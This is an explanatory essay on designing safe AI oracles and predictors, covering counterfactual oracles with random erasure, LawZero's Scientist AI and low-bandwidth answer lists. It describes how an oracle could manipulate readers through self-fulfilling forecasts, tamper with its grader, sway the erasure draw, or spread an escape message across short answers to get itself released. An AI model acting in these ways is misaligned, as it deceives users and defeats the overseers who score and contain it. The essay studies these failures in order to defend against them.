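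*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses these diagrams to analyze the counterfactual oracle. When people read the answer, it can change the world, but the reward is always zero. No arrow leads into the reward, so the oracle gains nothing from changing the world. When an erasure occurs, the oracle would gain from changing the world, but the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the world, so the answer can't affect it.

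Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the design as a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy, but the reward depends only on the counterfactual copy. They find a similarly safe structure in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, provided that the labels don't depend on the model's answers. A stock forecaster loses this protection if its labels are prices that moved because traders acted on its forecasts.

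A designer can use such diagrams as a checklist by drawing every route from the answer to the grade and making sure that erasure cuts each one. This check misses any route the designer forgot to draw. *Part I* also assumes a perfectly rational system that reasons causally. A commenter under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post about the design, described an oracle that instead treats its own answer as evidence of what similar oracles wrote before it. If it writes an escape message, earlier ones probably did too, and one of them may already be free and about to release it. No arrow leads from its answer to theirs, so the diagram doesn't show an incentive. This scenario is speculative, but the diagram alone can't rule it out.

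### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units and took only the company's identity as input. If nobody read the forecast, the profits were 25 for the first company, 24 for the second, and so on down to 0. If people read it, each company's profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast.

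The company earns 6 if nobody reads a forecast. If people read a forecast of 6, it earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast *x* satisfies *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives 10.5. An oracle graded on published forecasts could therefore announce 10.5 and be exactly right. The counterfactual oracle learns to announce 6, which is right only if nobody reads it.

The network learned only when its answers were erased. Its error on those answers fell to zero, but its error on answers that people read stayed well above zero. A fully trained oracle forecasts the profit a company would make if nobody read the forecast, and under the profit rule the actual profit is 30% higher once people have read it. This gives an average squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies.

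The experiment confirms that the scoring method produces the forecast it should. It provides little evidence about safety, because a network this small, trained this way, wouldn't have produced manipulative forecasts under any scoring rule.

### How often to hide an answer

An ideal oracle would give the same answers at any ε above zero, but a real one has to learn from its grades, and each graded answer must be withheld from the person who asked for it.

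| Erasure probability ε | Questions needed for 10,000 graded answers | Answers that users lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Users lose 10,000 answers in every row, since every graded answer is hidden from them. The erasure rate changes how many answers people read from a half-trained oracle. At 1%, they read 990,000 answers before training has used 10,000 grades, and at 10% they read only 90,000. This is a reason to start with a high rate and lower it later. A commenter in the forum thread *problems with counterfactual oracles* suggested going further by training the oracle until it is a useful predictor before anyone relies on it, then using erasures to keep it up to date.

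The right grading rate depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose a ministry asks 200 questions a day. At 1%, it collects two grades a day, or about 180 in three months. If most questions take three months to resolve, even the newest grades are mostly for answers given three months earlier. A ministry whose suppliers change every few weeks needs a higher rate.

Erasures also provide an ongoing check on accuracy. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on why the draw comes after the answer. If the oracle can't predict the draw, the graded answers are a fair sample of all its answers, and it can't be careful only on the answers that will be graded.

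A fair sample can still miss rare mistakes. If 10,000 graded answers include no gross error, the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. At an ε of 1%, that allows nearly 300 gross errors among the 990,000 answers that people read. The designer can choose ε by working backwards from the number of bad answers the ministry can tolerate to the number of grades it needs, and then to the rate that produces enough grades in time.

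Urgent questions should be subject to erasure too, although officials will want to exempt them. If the oracle can tell that a question is exempt, its reward will be zero whatever it writes, so it has no incentive to answer accurately. The oracle must also be unable to influence the draw that decides which answers are erased. Under squared error, erased answers score zero or below, while answers that people read always score zero, so an oracle that could make erasure less likely would gain by doing so.

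The zero reward also slows learning. If ε is 1% and the learner records a zero for every answer people read, the average difference in reward between good and bad answers becomes a hundred times smaller. The average penalties of 0.21 for stating 0.3 and 0.25 for stating 0.5 shrink to 0.0021 and 0.0025. Their order is the same, but the learner needs far more experience to detect it. One participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* thought the zeros could prevent the oracle from learning at all. Another proposed skipping the training step whenever people read the answer, which is in effect what Armstrong and O'Rourke did in their experiment.

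### Keeping the grader out of reach

The derivation assumes that the oracle can raise its grade only by forecasting well. Alex Turner, commenting on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning*, objected that the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. He argued that relying on that machine being very hard to hack has the same weakness as putting a dangerous system in a box.

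The post's author proposed keeping the answer in protected memory until the true result is known, then using a very simple program to measure how far the answer was from the result. This leaves much less to attack than a human judge would. Another commenter added that gradient descent, the usual training method, wouldn't reward hacking the grader. The author still came to agree that part of the problem remains. A model that optimizes for accuracy and one that optimizes for the grader's score behave identically until the second finds a way to tamper with the grader. Even a model that optimizes only for real accuracy could improve it by changing the event it predicted, if it could act outside its answers. The training method has to produce a model that ignores any influence it could have on the event, and erasure doesn't ensure this.

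The source of the result also needs protection from tampering. The ministry's grader reads an official register, so the oracle learns to predict what the register will show, which may differ from what happens at the factory. If the factory's owner can falsify the entry and the oracle foresees it, the oracle scores best by giving the false answer. In the post's more extreme version, a hostile government or AI system takes control of the grades, and the oracle, expecting this, gives answers that serve the attacker.

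### Questions that need somebody to act

The grader still needs a result when an answer is erased, so the outcome must become known even if nobody acts on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If the answer is erased and no doctor tries the treatment, the answer can't be graded and the oracle learns nothing. The question is useful only if doctors test the treatment whenever the answer is erased.

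The ministry's most important questions are of this kind. It can ask what the price of the antibiotic will be in March, because the market will supply the result. But if it asks whether reopening the line would end the shortage, it has to commit to reopening the line whenever the answer is erased, without having read the advice. This makes ε the rate at which the ministry runs real trials. Running a trial for one in every hundred such questions may be practical when the trial is a change of packaging, but hardly when it involves a factory.

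Questions whose answers take a long time to check are difficult for a similar reason. Everitt and colleagues give the example of how to keep the climate healthy for the next hundred years, where the answer couldn't be graded in time to train the system. For such questions, they suggest having two systems debate in front of a human judge, which makes the grade depend on a human reader again.

### Asking again after an erasure

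An official whose answer is erased will be tempted to ask another copy of the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, and the ministry example shows why. Suppose that officials always keep asking until they get to read an answer, *p*. When the first copy predicts what will happen if its own answer is erased, it must account for their reaction to *p*, so its best answer is 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Since the copies are identical, *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, and every copy reports 0.6. Retraining on published answers would reach the same self-consistent forecast, so erasure has achieved nothing. If the startup's founder kept asking in this way, the oracle would again have several self-consistent answers to choose from.

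A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested that the oracle also assume all its future answers will be erased. Armstrong replied that with *n* questions, the oracle would be describing a world with probability ε*ⁿ*. For three questions and an ε of 1%, that is one in a million. The frustrated user in such a world might behave very oddly. He preferred to lower ε and keep the ban on asking again.

A ban inside the ministry doesn't bind anyone else. One commenter under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning* imagined several groups, each with its own oracle for the stock market and its own random draw. When one group erases an answer, traders still read the others' forecasts and move prices accordingly. If the oracles are similar, each learns from outcomes shaped by forecasts much like its own, so they may end up making manipulative predictions even though none learns from its own published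 answers. The groups could prevent this by sharing one draw, so that they all erase their forecasts together, but each would have to trust its competitors to use it.

### The wrong world, or the right one

Heitzig objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. The person asking knows they will read it, so if the outcome depends on what they believe, he argues, the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. In the ministry example, the answer is 30%, but the chance becomes 45% once the ministry reads it.

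How much this matters depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.04 instead of 0.5, reading the answer would move the chance from 30% to only 31.2%, and few officials would care about the difference. With a large slope, the answer can be badly wrong, and a participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* noted that nothing limits the size of the error. But unlike an oracle graded on published forecasts, this one gains nothing by making the error larger or pushing it in a particular direction.

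People who want a warning often want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes for predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. In the Covid-19 example, every published forecast is wrong, but the counterfactual oracle still has a clear answer. If the government wouldn't act without a forecast, the wave is certain when nobody reads one, so the oracle predicts it. The government reads this prediction and imposes social distancing, and the wave doesn't come. The prediction was wrong about what followed, but it gave the government the information it needed.

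This defence works when people's response to a warning reduces the danger, but it fails when their response makes the danger worse, as when hospitals hoard an antibiotic because they expect a shortage. If the oracle answered 30%, hoarding would raise the chance of a shortage to 45%, so the answer would understate the risk to the people who read it. Good warnings that people heed also look like false alarms, so the ministry should judge the oracle by its erased answers.

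Conditional forecasts are better suited to people who want to know what will happen after they choose a response. Boeken and colleagues mention the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. The ministry could likewise ask what would happen to the line at each level of support it might offer, but it would then face the incentive problems that Hudson addresses with competing forecasters.

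### Hiding the answer only in the model

Holtman's own version gives users an answer every time. His oracle is a planner that can only display text on a screen. It learns from the real world how events unfold, then uses what it has learned to build a planning world, an imagined future in which it compares possible answers. In the planning world, people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that best predicts what happens there and displays it on the real screen. As before, the ministry gets a forecast for a world in which nobody read the answer.

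The difficulty is now in learning to predict how people behave after a blank screen, because the real screen is never blank and the oracle's records contain no examples. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures supply them, and Holtman describes these erasures as a kind of exploration. As a substitute, he suggests learning from occasions when people read an answer to an unrelated question. For example, a week in which officials read only about flu vaccines shows roughly what happens to the idle line when they have no forecast for it. This works if the answer they read revealed nothing about the line, so a forecast for the solvent market wouldn't qualify.

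*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly asks an AI system for a probability on the assumption that its output is deleted at once. It notes that if this assumption contradicts the system's training data, the probability is undefined and any number could appear valid. An oracle that has never had an answer go unread is close to this situation. Holtman's design also still has the second-oracle problem, because the people in the planning world may respond to a blank screen by asking another oracle.

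Actually erasing answers means losing them, but it lets the designer observe what happens when an answer goes unread, which Holtman's oracle has to infer. A designer could use the planning model for every answer and still erase one in a thousand to test the model. At 200 questions a day, the ministry would lose about 73 answers a year and gain as many checks on the model. Those checks are enough to reveal a large general error, but probably not an error confined to one drug.

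## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

Erasure removes the reward for steering readers, but a network may still acquire aims that the objective function doesn't include. The designer chooses only that function. Training then adjusts the network until its answers score well, and many internal mechanisms could produce the same answers on the training questions.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the objective rewards something people didn't intend, like the vial count that ignores people with epilepsy. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective may be right, but the network learns a different goal that leads to the same behaviour throughout training and testing and to different behaviour afterwards. Researchers call preventing this second failure inner alignment.

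### How human aims get into a text predictor

A language model first learns to predict text. People write to persuade, sell or organise, and *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on their writing learns how they pursue these goals as well as facts about the world. If a ministry asks such a model to continue a factory owner's letter requesting a subsidy, the most accurate continuation is persuasive and leaves out facts that would weaken the request. The model has no interest in the subsidy, but anyone who acts on the letter is relying on information selected to serve the owner's aims.

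Developers then usually reward the model for answers that human raters approve of, which encourages flattery. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that these two stages of training cause "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in the system's answers.

### The conditioning proposal of 2023

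In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues asked how people could safely use a system that only predicts. They compared a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into internet text and then into training data. The model treats a prompt as words the camera has recorded, infers what kind of world would have produced them, and predicts what text would come next. A user might supply the first page of a research project and ask for the page written a year later. To predict that page well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have discovered.

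"Conditioning Predictive Models" argues that conditioning a model trained to predict is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. It argues that inner alignment should be easier for prediction than for any other known objective, because prediction is a simple objective. It also assumes that the model will choose each output as the best prediction available, without using early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

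Their main fear was that the model would predict text written by another AI system with harmful aims. The ministry could run into this by asking for a very good report on ending the shortage. Suppose that AI systems will write 10% of such reports next year, and that 40% of theirs but only 2% of those by human panels will be as good as the one requested. A good predictor should then put the chance of an AI author at

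0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 69%.

When a ministry asks a predictive model for better advice, the model becomes more likely to imitate an AI capable of writing it. If that AI would hide a flaw in its plan, an accurate prediction of the plan will contain the same hidden flaw.

Hubinger and colleagues hoped to prevent this by choosing prompts that point to human authors. But a prompt can supply only observations, and an AI system could have written even a byline that names a human panel. The model may also make inferences that the user didn't foresee. For example, if the prompt says that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model with data showing that he grew up there might infer that there was an earthquake.

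The proposal suits a model trained only to predict text better than it suits today's assistants, which developers also train on human feedback. Even in 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether prediction was the best way to understand such assistants.

### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

The Scientist AI is also based on prediction, but it predicts whether statements are true instead of which words come next. It is being developed by LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal whose scientific director is Bengio.

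The first step, contextualisation, rewrites the training data. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a source said something at a particular time and place. For example, "The owner announced on 3 November that the idle line can restart in six weeks" is true even if the line can't restart by then. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would learn to repeat them, while a model trained on contextualised data would learn more about the people making them.

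The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets a probability of 0.05. Training moves Q towards the Bayesian posterior P(y | x, D), where D is a fixed dataset. Bayesian inference computes a posterior by starting with a prior probability for each possible explanation of the data and raising or lowering it according to how well the explanation fits.

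Let X be the claim that the line can restart in six weeks, with a prior of 40%. The owner wants a subsidy, so he would announce X with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. After his announcement, the probability of X is

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5.

Twenty newspapers reprint the announcement, but the probability of X stays at 0.5 because they would have reprinted it whether or not X was true. An independent inspector then confirms X, which she would do with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.1 if it is false, so the probability of X rises to 0.89. A text predictor would have learned from the newspapers that the sentence about six weeks is common.

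The posterior is honest in the limited sense that it depends only on the prior, the data and the set of explanations considered, but it can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated and non-strategic. Their guarantees concern how close the predictor is to this posterior and don't show that the posterior is close to the truth.

### Reasons that the Predictor has to check

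The dataset does not label X as true or false, so the Predictor must learn about it another way. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the data, and these must include "X is true" whenever a source asserts X. The Predictor then assigns a probability to X, and training adjusts this probability according to how well it helps to explain the records. A single fact about the line could explain the owner's announcement, the inspector's report and a supplier's order book. Bengio and colleagues expect that explaining many records with few facts will lead the Predictor to learn about facts as well as about what people say.

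The Explainer also helps with new questions. Asked whether the line will be running by March, it might propose the statement "the factory can get enough solvent". If the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.5, and gives the line a 55% chance with the solvent and 5% without, the answer is

0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.30.

The system can show the ministry this reasoning, including the solvent. For harder questions it samples many sets of statements and averages the results.

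Fornasiere and colleagues call the two parts a generator and an estimator. They don't require the generator to be trustworthy, and it can propose misleading arguments as long as the estimator judges them neutrally. This works best if the estimator's probabilities are perfectly consistent. Splitting a question into the cases where a statement is true and where it is false then gives the same total probability whichever statement is used, so a bad proposal only wastes time. Real networks are not perfectly consistent, so the generator's choice of statements could still shift the answer.

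In fields where nearly all the data are claims, the Predictor might also learn to treat "X is true" as "people like this say X". Bengio and colleagues expect that it won't, but they call this a premise to be tested and suggest using pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about X or about someone saying X. A tester could ask for the probability that a drug is safe and the probability that its manufacturer says it is safe. If the two numbers rise and fall together across hundreds of drugs, including ones whose manufacturers have lied, the Predictor has learned to predict what people say.

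### What consequence-invariant training forbids

LawZero illustrates the remaining danger with a Brazilian footballer who has to predict Brazil's World Cup results. He can predict a defeat and then play badly to make the prediction come true. A forecaster will learn to do this only if something rewards it for forecasts that came true through its own influence.

Consequence-invariant training removes that reward. The results of a deployed answer, real or predicted, must not affect how the Predictor is trained or which version its developers keep. This rules out reinforcement learning on what users do next and keeping whichever version forecasts best on live users. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, that kind of selection led learners to change their data.

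Developers may add the results to the dataset for a later training run. If the Predictor gave a probability of 60% and the line opened, the next Predictor is trained on both facts but is not rewarded for causing the opening. This protects only against selection by developers. Customers who keep switching to the vendor with the best record also select advisers by their consequences, and no training rule can stop them.

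A Predictor trained this way can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Users ask it how likely an event would be if the published answer were p. Separate code then decides which number to publish, using criteria that auditors can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the dataset small staged cases in which a forecast does change the outcome.

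### A random walk with a forecaster

Besides a ban on certain training signals, which is a rule about code, Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to have a mathematical property. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry, because it favours one outcome over another when everything else is equal. The test for this is to relabel the possible futures in a way that leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged, for example by swapping heads and tails on all future coin tosses. A predictor is consequence-invariant if no such relabelling changes its answers.

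Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this property. A half-trained network will make lopsided mistakes, so they require only that training treat two predictors alike if they differ by such a relabelling.

One example is a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at each tick. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy does not prevent the predictor from steering the counter. A predictor that always forecasts 75% is perfectly accurate, and it moves the counter an average of 50 steps to the right over 100 ticks.

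Swapping left and right leaves the past and the prior unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give a right step at any position and a right step at the mirror-image position probabilities that add up to 100%.

| What the forecasts do | Right step forecast at +3 | Right step forecast at −3 | Allowed by the mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards +5 from both sides | 75% | 75% | No |
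| Exert no pull | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Push towards 0 | 25% | 75% | Yes |
| Push away from 0 | 75% | 25% | Yes |

The mirror rule prevents a predictor from driving the counter to +5 from every starting value. As Bengio and colleagues note, it doesn't prevent a predictor from holding the counter at 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. For the same reason, it permits forecasts that drive the counter far from 0, as long as chance decides the direction of the first step. The rule therefore offers no protection if the harm to avoid is the counter ending up far from where it started.

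Real outcomes are rarely symmetric. A hospital with antibiotics differs from one without them in thousands of ways, and past events usually make one more likely than the other. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how many symmetries the system's questions can express, which they haven't analysed. They also say the property is difficult to check from a system's outputs. For now, the ban on selecting models by their consequences is more useful to designers, because an auditor can check it by reading the training code and release records.

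### The chance of a dangerous predictor

Training that has no tendency towards harm can still produce a harmful network by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of this. The designer specifies a harmful event H, and they assume that a guardrail withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates is too likely to cause H. A Predictor is dangerous if it makes H too likely despite the guardrail, usually because it underestimates the probability that its answers will cause H.

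A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, guardrail included, raises the log-odds of the harm H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds of an event with probability c are the natural logarithm of its odds, c/(1 − c). If A_safe is 0.69, the odds can double without exceeding the limit, so a harm that had a 1 in 1,000 chance anyway could rise to about 2 in 1,000. The probabilities come from the posterior, so the measure leaves out hazards that the data don't reveal.

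The training loss J measures a network's distance from the posterior and is zero only when they match. Bengio and colleagues sort networks into bands of similar loss. Two quantities then matter:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when the networks are random, before training. (It has nothing to do with the impact penalty R.)
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

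At any step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The probability is over training runs, which differ in their random starting points and in the order of the data. In this invented example, the dangerous networks are counted per 100 million.

| Loss band | Dangerous before training | Dangerous after training | Factor | Share of trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
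| High | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Middle | 100 | 200 | 2 | 30% |
| Low | 10 | 500 | 50 | 60% |

R_shell is 100 per 100 million and C_bad is 50, so the bound is 5,000 per 100 million, or 1 in 20,000. The actual figure is 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.6 × 500 = 361 per 100 million, about 14 times lower. The bound is loose because it combines the worst share from one band with the worst factor from another. An appendix to the paper gives a version that treats each band separately.

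The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share after training is by definition at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on how large the two factors are. If C_bad were a million in this example, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved, relative to the chosen prior |
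| The bound follows from the two factors | Proved |
| R_shell is small | Argued, not measured |
| C_bad is small | Argued, not measured |
| The trained Predictor comes close to the posterior on real questions | Assumed |
| The exact posterior, with its guardrail, stays within A_safe | Assumed |

### Whether the two factors are small

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires a combination of many errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. The chatbot might need to send 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users to harm them gradually, and the Predictor would have to misclassify all 10,000 as safe. If 1% of the networks in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

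They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because it does assume independence. A network that has never learned to recognise slow manipulation will misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one network in 1,000 has that blind spot, R_shell is at least 10⁻³ for this harm. They acknowledge in the appendix that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie along directions in which networks of similar loss vary widely. I expect shared blind spots to be common in neural networks, which makes this the weakest part of the argument.

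The argument for a small C_bad depends on consequence-invariant training. The training signal doesn't identify dangerous networks, so training can favour them only if danger happens to correlate with something it does reward, such as a good fit to the data. The argument is plausible, but such a correlation isn't far-fetched. If a dataset contains few examples of slow manipulation, training could reward a simple network that ignores it.

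Experiments can refute a claim that R_shell is small more easily than they can confirm it. Testers could search many networks with similar losses for dangerous behaviour, and finding it often would refute the claim. By the same statistical rule as for erased answers, showing that fewer than one in a million networks are dangerous would require testing about three million and finding none dangerous, even if the search never missed anything. Bengio and colleagues accept that such tests can't certify safety on their own, and that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

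Choosing A_safe also involves a trade-off. Lowering it from 0.69 to 0.1 would allow the odds of harm to rise by only about 10%, but more networks would then count as dangerous. If R_shell rose from one in a million to one in 10,000 as a result, and C_bad stayed at 50, the bound would weaken from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200. The ministry would then have less assurance of meeting its stricter definition of safety. The theorem doesn't determine which value is better. It is sensible to fix A_safe first, based on how much extra harm the public would accept, and then ask whether the evidence on R_shell and C_bad is good enough, though no such evidence exists at present.

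### Objections that Bengio and colleagues answer

A network trained only to predict might still develop an inner optimiser, a learned search process with its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process could cause serious harm only by consistently making many coordinated errors about safety, which the loss penalises and few networks would make. The penalty alone is a weak defence. If 10,000 fatal misjudgements occur among ten billion equally weighted questions, they carry only a millionth of the weight in the average loss. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require that safety questions have a guaranteed share of the training weight. This increases the penalty for these errors, but their argument still relies mainly on such errors being rare.

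Another objection is that a model may represent facts that it doesn't state. Paul Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge and illustrate it with a camera that guards a diamond. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, a model that predicts the camera's view will predict a diamond, even if it internally represents the theft. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, the Scientist AI addresses this by replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" The ministry could ask directly whether the diamond is in the vault, and the Explainer would have to give reasons that the Predictor can check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may represent things that it can't put into words.

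The prior or the dataset could also be biased. Bengio and colleagues recommend a broad prior that favours simple explanations, and contextualisation limits the damage from planted falsehoods by recording them only as things somebody said. If the evidence pointed to a hidden malicious agent, they argue, an accurate posterior would include that agent's harms in its estimates, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. But their analysis excludes deliberate manipulation of which data are chosen, and it leaves open whether the data contain enough information about the relevant hazards. If a manufacturer never released its records of liver damage, even a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly may predict that the drug is safe, and more training on the same data would not correct the error.

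### Outside criticism and progress so far

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which responds to the 2025 version of the proposal, doubts that a system can learn causes without acting. Data may show that hospitals with more antibiotics have more deaths, but we need an intervention, or some assumption about causes, to learn whether the antibiotics caused them. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The Predictor can also learn from other people's experiments, such as clinical trials. This seems enough for much of medicine, but not for questions nobody has tested. The post also argues that laboratories whose systems can explore will stay ahead, and that human data would bring back the characters that a text predictor learns to play. Contextualisation is meant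 to prevent the second problem, but no published experiment shows that it does.

Another criticism in the post is that a Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The Predictor only assigns probabilities, so other software has to propose the plans it evaluates. Even if the probabilities are honest, that software could still choose a plan with bad side effects, such as the idle line, unless someone also asks the Predictor about those effects.

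LawZero (2026) said in its announcement of the theorem that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the training target, since a predictor that exactly matched the posterior would be as accurate as the data allow and have no hidden aims. It isn't true of the whole system, which gives no answer when the guardrail intervenes. Its developers must also do without the live user feedback that competitors can use to improve their products.

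LawZero's publications up to July 2026 don't describe a working Scientist AI. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and that they were testing each component at increasing scale. The July paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't give a completed algorithm for it, and leaves approximating the posterior efficiently to future work. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions and is also working on agents built around the Predictor.

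The network in this design must start from random weights, so developers can't use the cheapest method, which is to adapt an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues still think it would be useful to fine-tune such a model on contextualised data and compare its honesty and reasoning with those of ordinary models. A developer could try this now, but a good result wouldn't show that the bound applies, because the model would already have learned from human text in the usual way.

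## Limiting the possible answers and the period that counts

LawZero's training method is meant to produce a predictor with no preferences about outcomes, but nobody has yet shown that it does. A designer can also limit the damage from a system with unknown aims by restricting which answers it may give and which results count towards its score.

### A list of harmless answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the low-bandwidth oracle alongside the counterfactual one. The low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list of answers that people have already judged harmless, and its score depends on only one answer. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke still assume that some message would persuade people to release the oracle and that the oracle would send it if it could, but a two-word list almost certainly prevents it from doing so.

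For the antibiotic shortage, the ministry might list 32 measures it would be willing to take. The oracle returns a number from 1 to 32, which takes five bits, since each bit doubles the number of possible answers. That is about as much information as one letter of the alphabet, which leaves no room for a persuasive argument or for any mention of the solvent.

If nobody can list the permitted answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. This works better against persuasion than against error, because even a one-bit answer can do harm if it is wrong. For example, a wrong "yes" to "Is this dose safe?" can kill a patient.

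A longer list is more useful but riskier. In the table below, the list is a random sample of plans whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each answer, and each answer they approve still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous.

| Answer length | Permitted answers | Average value of the best plan listed | Chance that the list contains a dangerous answer | Review time |
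|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 67 | 0.02% | 20 minutes |
| 5 bits | 32 | 97 | 0.3% | 5 hours |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 99.9 | 10% | 171 hours |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | almost 100 | almost 100% | 87 working years |

An oracle that searches for the highest score will find the one dangerous answer whenever that answer scores well, even though a system that answered at random would seldom pick it. The designer should therefore look at the chance that the list of possible answers contains any dangerous answer. In this example, going from five bits to ten adds three points of value and makes that chance thirty times larger.

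The designer can decide how long the list of possible answers should be from the risk they will tolerate. If one candidate answer in 100 is dangerous and reviewers miss one in 100 of those, about 1 in 10,000 approved answers is dangerous. If the designer accepts a 1% chance that the list contains a dangerous answer, the list can hold about 100 answers. The ministry can estimate how often reviewers miss dangerous answers by planting known ones among the candidates.

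The evenly spread values make short lists look better than they are. In practice the best plan may be worth many times more than the rest, and it may be one that nobody would have thought to list, such as a way to make the drug without the solvent.

### Splitting a long answer

Suppose the ministry trusts no message longer than five bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. It could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Reviewers would have approved 32 + 32 = 64 half-answers, which combine into 32 × 32 = 1,024 whole answers that nobody has vetted.

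For example, one oracle might choose among 32 solvents for a new production process and the other among 32 temperatures. Chemists routinely use every solvent and temperature on the lists, but one pairing might produce a toxic by-product. If both oracles are graded on the pairing, both gain from completing whichever pair scores best. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst case, the two answers together form a message that gets both oracles released.

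Their rule is to grade each part of an answer, and shut down the oracle that gave it, before asking for the next part. This works when the ministry is looking for a contaminated batch in one of 32 districts with 32 warehouses each. The first oracle names a district, inspectors test a pooled sample from it, and the oracle receives its grade. A second oracle then names a warehouse, too late to affect the first one's score. The rule can't help with the solvent and the temperature, because nobody can tell whether the solvent was a good choice until they know the temperature. In that case, the ministry has to vet all 1,024 pairs or ask a smaller question.

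A single oracle can also build up a long message over time. Two hundred five-bit answers a day add up to 1,000 bits, or about 200 letters of text. A list of allowed answers doesn't prevent this. The scoring period has to end with each answer, so that no answer earns credit for what later ones achieve.

### Questions whose best answer stays the same

People read every answer that a low-bandwidth oracle gives, so its answers can again come true because people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" when the answer that would be best if the oracle left a blank is still the best once the oracle has answered, even if answering changes what happens. On such questions, the oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would, without anyone having to hide answers.

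The question "Which of our 32 regions will use the most antibiotic this winter?" can pass this test. Suppose the capital region would use 40,000 vials and the next region 25,000, and the oracle's answer leads pharmacists in the region it names to stock up by an extra 10%. Naming the second region would raise its use to only 27,500 vials, so the capital would still use the most whichever region the oracle named.

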